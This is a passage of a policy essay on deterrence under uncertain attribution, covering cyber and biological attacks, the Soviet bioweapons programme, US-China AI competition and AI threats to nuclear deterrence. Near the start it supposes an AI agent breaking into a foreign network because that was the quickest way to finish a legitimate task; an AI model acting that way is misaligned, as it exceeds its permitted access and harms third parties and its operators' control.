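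AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, further complicate attribution. One company may have built the model, a second may own the computers it runs on, and an unknown customer may have given it the task. Investigators often look at the language and style of malicious code for clues about its author. If an AI model wrote the code, they may be able to identify the model from the style, but not which of its many users was responsible. A company that runs the model on its own servers may have records that lead to the user, which would make attribution easier than for ordinary hacking. The developer of a model that anyone can download has no such records.

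It may also be unclear whether anyone intended the attack. An AI agent with a legitimate task might break into a foreign network because that was the quickest way to finish. A threat of retaliation can't deter an act that nobody chose, though it can give operators a reason to supervise their agents more closely. If victims accept "the agent did it by itself" as an excuse, governments that did order attacks will use it too.

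The number of suspects is also growing. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 of computing to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. That price would deter few attackers, although ordinary users would also face safeguards.

### What doubt does to the threat

In the first section's nuclear example, the attacker was almost sure to be identified and punished. Suppose a covert biological or cyber attack has the same gain of 100 and the same retaliation cost, C, of 1,000, but the chance of identifying the attacker, a, is only 0.3. Suppose the chance of retaliation after identification, r, also falls to 0.2, because a leader with uncertain evidence hesitates to retaliate. The expected cost is now 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 60, which is less than the gain, so the attacker expects to come out ahead.

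If a defence halves the expected gain to 50, the attack is no longer worthwhile, even if nobody gets better at identifying the attacker. Better evidence could have the same effect, but with r still at 0.2, a would have to rise above 0.5.

Matching the attacker's weapon does not by itself raise either number. Having a stock of pathogens or a fleet of hacking agents doesn't help a country trace an outbreak or a cyberattack, or make its leader surer of the case against a suspect. In the illustration of the Joint Chiefs' case, a limited reply in kind deterred the attack only because the attacker was 90 per cent sure of being identified. If a falls to 0.3, the expected cost drops from 108 to 0.3 × 0.6 × 200 = 36, and the attack is no longer deterred.

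Doubling the punishment, C, to 2,000 would also work in theory, because it raises the expected punishment from 60 to 120. But a nuclear power can already inflict enormous damage, and a leader who might be punishing the wrong country has more reason to hesitate as the punishment gets worse.

### A model with several suspects

Multiplying the punishment by the chance of identification treats each attacker separately. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show that this leaves out an important effect, because the evidence against one suspect depends on how the others behave. Their model has one defender and several possible attackers, and it runs in two stages:

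1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity, by chance, and decides whether to strike.
2. The defender sees a signal, meaning all its evidence about whether someone attacked and who it was. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

The defender wants to punish only the guilty. If it gains y from punishing any suspect but loses 1 if that suspect is innocent, it should retaliate when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. With a benefit of 0.3, for example, it needs to be more than 70 per cent sure. Each attacker weighs its gain from attacking against the added risk of retaliation, the difference p₁ − p₀ from the discussion of Iraq.

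The signal can mislead the defender in three ways.

| Error | A case from cyber conflict | A biological equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attack | For over a year, Iran put the damage from the Stuxnet worm down to faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage | Doctors take an attack for a natural outbreak |
| False alarm | In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian intrusion that was really a test by hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party | A government takes a natural outbreak for an attack |
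| Wrong culprit | In 1998 the Pentagon blamed Iraq for intrusions by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel | A government blames the wrong state |

The 1998 mistake could have had serious consequences. The United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq when it detected intrusions that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and it sent a strike team there.

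### How one aggressive state gives cover to the others

Suppose a defender must be more than 70 per cent sure before it retaliates, and has two suspects, North and South. A certain kind of evidence turns up after 80 per cent of South's attacks and 20 per cent of North's. If the two attack equally often, this evidence makes South 80 per cent likely to be guilty, and the defender retaliates. If North starts attacking three times as often as South, the same evidence makes South only 57 per cent likely to be guilty (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 3 × 0.2) = 0.57), and the defender does not retaliate.

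South has become safer without doing anything, so it has a reason to attack more. In the model, whenever one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. This escalation is limited because a state that attacks more also attracts more suspicion, and it settles at a single equilibrium. Wolitzky told MIT News that an instinct to retaliate against Russia and China after every cyberattack "gives North Korea and Iran impunity". A threat aimed only at the most dangerous rival can therefore fail even if that rival believes it.

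States can also create this cover deliberately by imitating other attackers. Baliga and colleagues extend the model to include such imitation and find that the best state to imitate is one that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to recognise. Russian hackers have used Iranian tools and North Korean IP addresses.

The model was designed for cyberattacks, but its logic also applies to biology, where false alarms are a bigger problem. Natural outbreaks are far more common than attacks, so a defender who sees an unusual disease should usually start by assuming it is natural. That assumption can let an attacker avoid suspicion without imitating another state.

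### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Some improvements in a defender's information lead to more attacks, because attackers who know about them change their behaviour. If attackers' behaviour stayed the same, more information would always help the defender. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which North Korea is the only suspect and the United States retaliates when it is at least 50 per cent sure that North Korea attacked. At first, an ambiguous trace, such as traffic from North Korean servers, appears after 75 per cent of attacks and 25 per cent of the time when there is no attack. North Korea takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack. A trace is then equally likely to mean an attack or a false alarm (0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 × 0.25), so the United States is just sure enough to retaliate some of the time.

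American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it after a quarter of all attacks. The United States always retaliates when it finds the code. The ambiguous trace now appears without the code after only half of attacks, so the probability of guilt after such a trace falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and the United States stops retaliating on that evidence. In the example, North Korea's gain from an attack is a third of the harm it would suffer from retaliation, so a one-in-four chance of punishment isn't enough to deter it. It attacks more often, until it strikes at a third of its opportunities and the ambiguous trace alone is again 50 per cent likely to mean an attack.

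Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the defender can't tell who carried them out. In another hypothetical case, Iran needs to be 75 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates, and it misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect them all, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer be sure enough when the evidence points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating in those cases, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. As a result, when the evidence points to Israel, the probability that Israel is guilty drops from 76 to 62 per cent, below the 75 per cent Iran needs. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both rivals attack whenever they can.

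These results depend on the numbers, but some improvements always strengthen deterrence in Baliga and colleagues' model. One is reducing false alarms. Another is detecting more attacks, provided that the defender identifies the newly detected attackers correctly or can still tell suspects apart as well as before. A reliable way to rule out a biological attack is therefore valuable, because any remaining suspicion is then better founded.

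In the model, a defender can do even better by committing to a retaliation policy in advance, which reduces attacks by every potential attacker. The best policy is to retaliate more after clear evidence and sometimes less after ambiguous evidence. Such a commitment might also ease the commitment trap that Sagan describes, since a president who had promised to act only on clear evidence would not feel bound to respond to a doubtful case.

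In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it. A defender who is unsure of the culprit may use the milder weapon when it would otherwise have used the harsher one, and attackers expect this. This supports the officials who objected to milder options in 1969. The Joint Chiefs could still be right if a president would not order a nuclear reply at all, because a milder weapon would then add a usable option instead of replacing a harsher punishment. The model also leaves out some harms of harsh retaliation, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

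### Tracing engineered DNA

Investigators with a sample of an engineered organism may be able to learn something about its maker. Genetic engineers choose among many standard pieces of DNA and ways of joining them, and the combination can be distinctive even if each choice is common. Researchers have trained AI systems to recognise these combinations in plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that laboratories share through a public repository.

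Programs that trace engineered DNA to the laboratory that made it have quickly become more accurate. *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (Nielsen and Voigt, 2018) describes a program trained on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories, which named the right laboratory 48 per cent of the time. Later tools reached 70 and 76 per cent, according to *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook and colleagues, 2021). In that challenge, a public competition held in 2020, the best entry picked the right laboratory from more than 1,300 in 81.9 per cent of cases. *PlasmidGPT* (Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a further improvement with a model trained on more than 153,000 plasmids. Another study identified the right country out of 33 for over 75 per cent of plasmids, which could help if the laboratory is secret.

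An investigator can't expect the same accuracy after an attack. In these tests, every sequence came from a laboratory already represented in the software's training data, and a secret weapons laboratory doesn't contribute to public repositories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) points out that the legitimate laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens mostly don't contribute either. Samples from a real outbreak may be incomplete, and an attacker may try to mislead investigators. Most of the software also doesn't show how it reached its answer, so an accused government could easily dismiss the result. Even a correct match shows only where someone made the organism, not who released it or on whose orders.

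Investigators also have to establish that someone engineered the organism. *Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler, Bader and colleagues, 2024) reports a blind test of a tool for this on 100 samples. The tool caught 62 per cent of the samples that contained inserted DNA and correctly cleared 95 per cent of the others. It took less than two hours, compared with five days for a version in which experts reviewed the results.

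Although the tool clears 95 per cent of samples without inserted DNA, most of its alarms in ordinary disease monitoring could still be false, because most samples would be natural. Suppose that one in 100 contains inserted DNA. Among 10,000 samples, the tool would flag 62 of the 100 engineered ones and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct. Many of those correct alarms would come from harmless products of ordinary research. A flag therefore justifies an investigation but is very weak grounds for retaliation.

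More recent work has focused on speed and on AI-designed DNA. In 2026 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave teams 24 hours to search 600 to 800 terabytes of simulated data for signs of a released or altered pathogen. DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) quotes an official crediting the best teams with "orders of magnitude improvements over current tools" but gives no accuracy figures.

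AI-designed DNA normally carries no record of which model generated it. In *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested a hidden mark that a model adds as it generates a sequence, and their detector found all 3,088 marked test sequences. Such marks could help trace accidents and clear researchers who use marked models. They would do little to identify a government that builds its own model without the mark.

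The United States has yet to turn this research into a working national system. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues judge that the country cannot recognise signatures that match no known pathogen, or quickly combine health, police and intelligence data. Its ability to detect known organisms is fragmented, and its cooperation with other countries is declining after it left the World Health Organization and brought health staff home. In 2025 the federal government also withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, though a court has blocked part of the cuts while a lawsuit continues.

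They want Washington to build these capabilities and advertise them, since an attacker that can't count on staying hidden may hold back. The Pentagon seems to agree. Tune reports that its officials consider the technical ability to attribute attacks part of what makes deterrence credible. Advertising makes sense because *a* in the inequality is the attacker's own estimate. But a capable state can also read the published test results, and will know that genetic evidence alone is unlikely to identify it. The threat is more convincing if intelligence from inside the attacker's government could also expose it, since careful laboratory work can't stop an informer from revealing who was responsible.

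### Attackers with no territory

A terrorist group may have no cities, army or economy to threaten, so even certain identification may not deter it. Suppose the group would gain 100 from an attack and lose 50 if punished. It expects a 90 per cent chance of being identified and, if identified, a 90 per cent chance of being punished. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 = 40.5, which is less than the gain, so it still has reason to attack. To deter it, defences would have to give the attack about a 60 per cent chance of failing.

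Some groups have more to lose, and Mauroni's point that terrorist leaders also weigh their losses applies to leaders who value their lives, their money or a safe place to live. The threat can extend to a government that shelters or supplies them, but investigators then have to prove that government's role as well. A person acting alone is even harder to deter by military means. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the anthrax letters came from inside an American defence laboratory, and there was no foreign country to retaliate against. The relevant measures were the threat of arrest and prison, and closer control over who could handle the organism.

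CGSR concludes that deterrence will have to be tailored to particular actors and types of attack, and that governments will have to accept some biological insecurity. Matching an adversary's capabilities is least useful against terrorist groups. A state would gain nothing by using a pathogen against such a group, and keeping its own stocks would create another opportunity for theft by insiders.

Non-state groups also make it harder to deter states, because a government can blame its own attack on any group that could plausibly have carried it out. Russia used this kind of deception when its hackers posed as a lone Romanian.

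### Does AI widen access to biological weapons?

The number of such suspects depends partly on whether AI lets people without a state programme's resources make biological weapons. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say in their summary that capabilities once limited to states are increasingly available to others. They attribute this to AI that supplies biological knowledge or helps design organisms, and to cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. They are more cautious in their chapter on attribution, where they say that such advances "may further reduce the technical barriers".

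The cautious version fits the evidence better. AI systems can now write DNA sequences and explain a great deal of biology, so expert knowledge is clearly easier to get than it was. How much this helps someone who wants to cause harm is less clear, because an attack also takes materials, practical skill and a run of successful laboratory work. A model's score on a biology test measures only knowledge. The most useful evidence would come from experiments that compare what people can do in a laboratory with and without AI, using harmless substitutes, though these would reveal little about how many people want to attempt an attack.

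Access could also widen unevenly. AI may help a trained biologist who lacks one skill much more than it helps a beginner, in which case the main danger would come from small, competent groups and from states with modest programmes. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require developers to test advanced models for biological risks before release, and DNA suppliers to screen customers and the sequences they order. Screening also supports deterrence, because a supplier's records may help investigators trace an organism later.

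If access does widen, the effect on deterrence will depend on who gains it. In the model, suspicion depends on how likely each party is to attack, so a thousand newly capable universities would give an attacker little cover, but a handful of violent groups could give it a lot. Some of those groups would also have too little to lose to be deterred by any threat of punishment, so a government would have to rely on making their attacks fail.

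## Whether matching provokes the rival

A state that matches its rival's weapons hopes to discourage an attack, but the rival may see a new threat and arm further. The political scientist Robert Jervis described both possibilities in a 1976 book, and *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on the book, contrasts them. In the deterrence model, weakness leads to war. A state makes concessions to improve its rival's behaviour, but the rival concludes that threats work, demands more, and may then ignore a genuine warning. In the spiral model, threats lead to war. A state arms itself or punishes its rival to make it back down, but the rival becomes frightened and more aggressive. The first state then decides that it has been too mild and does more of the same.

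The models imply opposite policies, and the right choice depends largely on the rival. According to the notes, firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because such a state will take any concession as weakness. Threats are more dangerous against a state that believes it is only protecting itself. A government often can't tell which kind of rival it faces. Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss.

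### Two conditions that make the dilemma severe

The spiral model depends on the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, identified two conditions that make the dilemma severe. The first is that offence has the advantage, meaning it is easier to destroy a rival's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The second is that offensive and defensive measures look alike, so a state that only wants safety buys the same weapons as an aggressor.

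| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive measures look alike | Doubly dangerous: arms races and pressure to strike first | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
| The two can be told apart | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed | Doubly stable |

Suppose one state spends 100 on new weapons. If defence has the advantage, its rival may need to spend only 50 to offset them. If the rival's purchases also look threatening, the first state spends 25 in reply, the rival spends 12.5, and the race fades after the two have spent about 200 in all. If offence has the advantage and it takes 150 to offset 100, each reply is bigger than the last: 100, 150, 225, 338. But if the rival can respond with something plainly defensive, such as fortifications, the first state has no threat to answer and the race stops.

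Jervis also explains that a state able to survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before responding, so it "need not match, or more than match" its rival's weapons in peacetime. Before the United States built the hydrogen bomb, American officials argued about whether it was in that position. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. People who disagree about matching a rival's AI are often disagreeing about whether their country could tolerate the rival's lead.

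Biological weapons meet Jervis's first condition only in part. A population is hard to protect against disease, which favours the attacker, but a nuclear power that fell behind in biological weapons could still retaliate, so it had a wide margin of safety. Whether offence and defence look alike depends on the stage of the work. Early weapons research can look like vaccine research, but a stock of filled bombs is much harder to explain as medical work. By these tests the superpowers should have been able to avoid a biological arms race, especially after the United States gave up its arsenal, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme instead.

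### How the Soviet programme grew

The Soviet Union did not start its biological weapons programme to match anyone. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), an arms control scholar's testimony to Congress, says that the programme began in 1928, when no other country had one and neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy. Russia had recently suffered German gas attacks and then terrible epidemics during its civil war. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germ weapons against any enemy that used them first. Other Soviet leaders considered this a serious indiscretion because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

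Foreign programmes mattered more after 1945. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives three reasons why the Soviet effort grew in those years. The Red Army had captured scientists from Japan's large wartime programme. An article and a book by the American scientist Theodor Rosebury had persuaded Soviet leaders that biological weapons were useful. Moscow had also learned of the joint US, British and Canadian programme, which it may have wanted to match.

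The clearest sign of matching is a secret decree that the Soviet leadership issued on 17 August 1967. It reviewed the evidence of an extensive American chemical and biological programme and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Zilinskas's source is the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, who found the decree listed in an archive index but could not obtain the text. If the description is right, the American arsenal, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended as a deterrent, gave Moscow a reason to build such weapons.

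Even so, the Soviet programme was doing badly by the late 1960s. One of its scientists, Igor Domaradskij, later said military commanders had considered closing it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories pushed out genetics for decades. When the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the Soviet Union therefore had its own reasons to stop.

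According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. (Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971.) The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972, and the programme violated the treaty from the day it took effect in 1975. The new work used genetic engineering, and much of it took place in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a large test site. In a crisis, it could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

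### Why Moscow expanded it

Zilinskas finds six factors behind the decision, several of which have little to do with the United States. The old programme gave supporters of a new one an institution to build on, civilian industry provided cover, and the leadership expected to keep the secret. The armed forces wanted almost any new technology the West developed. The General Staff judged that the overall military balance favoured the United States, and worried about China after the border fighting of 1969.

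The remaining factor was lobbying by scientists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw that the West was pulling ahead in molecular biology. He argued that the United States would probably use genetic engineering for weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. He reportedly said the leadership would never pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but several former colleagues agreed that weapons did not interest him and that he wanted money and influence for biology. Sponsors can therefore use a rival's capability to argue effectively for a programme they want for other reasons.

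Many Soviet officials distrusted the American renunciation. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that they had to as well. Open American publications may have added to the suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a lead article on weapons that might affect some ethnic groups more than others. An article like that published in Moscow would almost always have had official approval.

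The distrust probably varied by level. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for new weapons, and few decision-makers had the information to challenge its claims. Brezhnev may also have had aggressive ambitions. In 1971 he reportedly told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would use better relations to obtain Western technology, continue its "massive military programs", and return to a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. This seems to fit the deterrence model's description of an aggressor, though he may have been trying to satisfy opponents of better relations, who were pressing him at the time.

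### The American deception

The United States encouraged the belief that it was cheating. Leitenberg says that from 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to deceive Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet expansion. Leitenberg's slides for a 2013 talk (posted by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland) name Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, as one channel for the earlier deception.

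In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asks whether American intelligence had been too clever. Ending the intelligence operation did not undo its effects. In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, notes on a talk by Leitenberg, the historian Wellerstein (2012) asks who would have believed a statement that the earlier reports were false.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas have not always described the deception's effect in the same way. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of their 2012 history, reports that they called the operation "a horrendous mistake". According to the review, it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never stopped. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former officials and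 senior scientists, and had found no mention of the deception in Central Committee documents. Soviet intelligence also never found the supposed American programme.

This evidence supports Leitenberg's conclusion but doesn't settle the question. The documents date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision, so it is not surprising that they leave out a 1970 intelligence report. The papers from 1971 are still secret, and few people were ever cleared to know how leaders made such decisions. Zilinskas's six factors don't include the deception and would probably have been enough to produce the decision without it. But if some generals were undecided, false evidence of an American programme would have helped supporters of a Soviet one make their case.

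### Three ways to read the case

Supporters of matching can argue that the Soviet Union took advantage of American disarmament. This is at least partly true, and the slides posted by CISSM list the chance of a unilateral advantage among the possible Soviet motives. But the argument also requires that an American arsenal would have discouraged the Soviet expansion. The arsenal had not discouraged the Soviet programme before 1969, and the decree of 1967 suggests that it had encouraged the programme.

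Critics of matching can argue that Moscow armed because it thought America was still arming. That fits the spiral model, though the weapons Moscow feared no longer existed. If so, the United States should have made its restraint easier to believe, above all by not lying about it. But Soviet statements of fear are poor evidence. According to Leitenberg, Moscow had been accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949 and had invented every case. Fear also does not easily explain why the programme lasted two decades while Soviet intelligence looked for an American counterpart and found nothing.

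The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against a West that had none. This supports the view that nuclear and conventional forces were enough to deter a biological attack, but only weakly, because the superpowers never fought a war in which Moscow might have wanted to use biological weapons. The purpose of the weapons is also unclear. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a plan to follow nuclear strikes on American cities with waves of disease. But Leitenberg found no Soviet system that could have delivered biological weapons to the continental United States outside Alaska, and infers that the targets were in Europe and China.

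The programme may also have continued largely for internal reasons, a possibility that neither of Jervis's models covers. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government to close it on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev was giving up large numbers of other weapons at the time, but he denied that this programme existed and did not shut it down. His military lied to him, and he had little political strength left. If a programme depends mainly on the officials and scientists who run it, a rival may not be able to influence it much by arming or disarming.

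We can't determine from the Soviet expansion alone whether fear or ambition drove it. Suppose an analyst considers the two motives equally likely, and expects a fearful leadership to expand such a programme 60 per cent of the time and an ambitious one 80 per cent of the time. Learning that Moscow expanded its programme would raise the analyst's probability of ambition only from 50 to 57 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.4). Records of what Soviet leaders told one another in 1971 would be far more useful, for the reason Jervis gives when he directs historians to the archives.

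The case shows that a rival may not follow a unilateral renunciation, and that a state can break an unverified treaty for many years. It also shows that a state with other strong forces can live with a rival's biological monopoly without being attacked. It does not show what Moscow would have done if the United States had kept its weapons, or how a weaker country would have fared.

### When defensive research looks offensive

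Soviet suspicion had one reasonable basis, because American defensive work included some study of attack. Nixon's classified order of November 1969 allowed this where it was needed to design defences. Nobody can tell whether a vaccine or a detector will work without some idea of what an enemy might release. But a foreign government that learned of such work could not be sure that it would remain defensive.

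Jervis found the same problem in submarine warfare. A state that keeps its nuclear missiles on submarines needs to know whether an enemy could find the submarines, so it has a reason to study how to detect them. This research can alarm a rival even when both governments are honest, because it might one day expose the rival's own submarines.

The National Security Archive notes that New York Times reporters published their main findings about American defensive research on biological weapons a week before the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and had made only harmless organisms in it. The Pentagon also planned to recreate an altered organism that Russian scientists had described, to check whether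 the American vaccine worked against it.

The government called the three projects threat assessment, and the stated aims were plausible. The bomb was the hardest to defend, because the BWC bans delivery weapons too, and officials disagreed about whether a copy made for testing was legal. If American inspectors had found the same projects in Russia, they would probably have reported a violation. The disclosures came only weeks after the United States rejected the draft verification protocol.

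The Soviet programme used this ambiguity to disguise its offensive purpose. According to slides posted by CISSM, Biopreparat told the public that its institutes did civilian work, and told many of its own employees that they were preparing defences. At one institute with a staff of 4,200, only 30 people had the clearance that covered the offensive purpose. Most of the others would have described their work to a visitor much as staff at an honest defensive laboratory would.

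A state can therefore provoke its rival without building any weapons. It can reduce this risk by announcing its more alarming projects in advance, keeping quantities small, and letting foreign scientists see the work. Governments resist these steps because each gives a real enemy some advantage. But secrecy is also risky, because a rival that discovers a hidden project will wonder what else is hidden.

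### Action and reaction in AI

Offensive and defensive capabilities are harder to tell apart in AI than in biology. The same data centre can train a model for business, defence or attack, and a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them. Whether offence has the advantage is less clear, because that depends on how fast defenders can repair the flaws attackers find. Even if offence has no advantage, on Jervis's account the United States and China should have trouble judging each other's intentions.

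Each side already justifies military AI by the need to gain an advantage over rivals, in the Pentagon's memorandum on AI strategy and the *PLA Daily* article on the Iran war. Ovchinnikov's lobbying shows why these stated motives should be treated with caution. Officials and companies that want money for AI have an incentive to mention the rival, even if the rival isn't why they want the money.

The clearest demonstrated reaction is in trade. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for chips, motors and weapons. In November both governments suspended their new measures for a year. The timing and the matching suspensions are good evidence that these moves were connected, although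 the two governments were also fighting over tariffs. But they show how the countries bargain over supplies, not that one country's AI programme caused the other's to grow.

The effect of the American chip controls is harder to isolate. The United States first imposed broad limits on China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. China had already created a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014 and published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The controls therefore did not start China's effort, but they gave China a strong new reason to make its own chips.

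Events in 2025 suggest that such a reaction may be hard to reverse. Washington blocked sales of a less powerful Nvidia chip, the H20, to China in April and agreed to allow them again in July. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. The controls may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers. Beijing may also have wanted to protect its own chipmakers, and would have discouraged purchases anyway. Controls can slow China down while making it more determined, so greater effort does not prove that they have failed.

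Timing can mislead in the other direction too. China's DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and the next day OpenAI and its partners announced that they intended to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. The investment was unlikely to be a response to R1, because a project of that size takes more than a day to plan. American companies also compete for customers and would be building data centres even if China had no AI industry.

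Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted a lack of good public evidence that China is racing to AGI. This counts against a full spiral. If China is not racing, part of the American effort is a response to a race that China has not joined, though that effort could still prompt China to start racing.

Some ways of keeping up provoke a rival more than others. Protecting computer networks does little to threaten China, but export controls are designed to weaken it, so Beijing can't easily see them as purely defensive, whatever Washington intends. The controls may still be worthwhile if the delay they cause is valuable enough, but any extra effort China makes in response counts against them.

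## Whether nuclear weapons deter a state with superior AI

A nuclear power can safely fall behind in AI if its nuclear weapons will still protect it. American officials reasoned this way about biological weapons in 1969, since disease does not damage missiles. AI is a harder case, because a state with much better AI might find its rival's missiles, block the order to fire them, or shoot them down.

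Amodei is not sure the nuclear deterrent would hold. He suggests that powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, influence the people who run nuclear forces, or hack the satellites that detect missile launches. A rival might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment for a nuclear response. He accepts that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

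Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more confident in the deterrent. In a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, they argued that a state able to retaliate after a nuclear attack can refuse demands on the issues it cares about most, however advanced its rival is. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over issues for which Russia would risk nuclear war. To overcome a rival's deterrent, a state would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), disable its command networks, or stop the missiles it fired in retaliation.

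### Why finding most of the weapons is not enough

Suppose a country has 10 missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of destroying all 10.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all 10 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
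| 99.9% | 99% |

A submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so even one surviving submarine could destroy the attacker's main cities. Other weapons make it harder to destroy the whole arsenal. If the attacker must also hit 100 mobile missiles, with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it has only about a 22 per cent chance of destroying all the missiles and submarines.

The assumption that each submarine is detected independently matters a great deal. A sensor that made the whole ocean transparent would expose all 10 submarines together, and if it failed, all 10 would survive. In the first section's figures, the attacker gains 100 from success and loses 1,000 if the victim retaliates. If each submarine has an independent 95 per cent chance of being found, the expected loss from retaliation is about 400, which is enough to deter an attack. If a single sensor has a 95 per cent chance of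 exposing them all, the expected loss falls to 50, which is too little to deter one. Real leaders may fear losing their cities far more than these numbers imply, but a single breakthrough that exposes everything is clearly more dangerous than steady improvement against each target.

An attacker would also have to trust a plan that it could never rehearse. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want another war or the role of aggressor.

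A partly successful strike is harder to judge. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, writes in a summary of it that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. Supporters of counterforce disagree, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In their view, AI that could destroy most of a rival's arsenal would make a leader's threats more believable in a crisis, even if nobody wanted to carry them out. A state could therefore gain some bargaining power from AI long before it could disarm a rival completely.

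### Submarines

To destroy a rival's nuclear-armed submarines at sea, an attacker would have to find every one on patrol, track them all, and sink them within minutes of one another. Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a British and a French submarine that hit each other in the Atlantic in 2009.

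AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar that looks for wakes on the surface. It could also guide underwater drones. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines large fleets of radar satellites, and others with lasers that could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Drones would then follow whatever the satellites found.

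Better software would still have to deal with false alarms. A search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine or noise. If a system makes a million decisions an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000, it raises 240 false alarms a day. Its operators can make it less sensitive, but then it misses more submarines.

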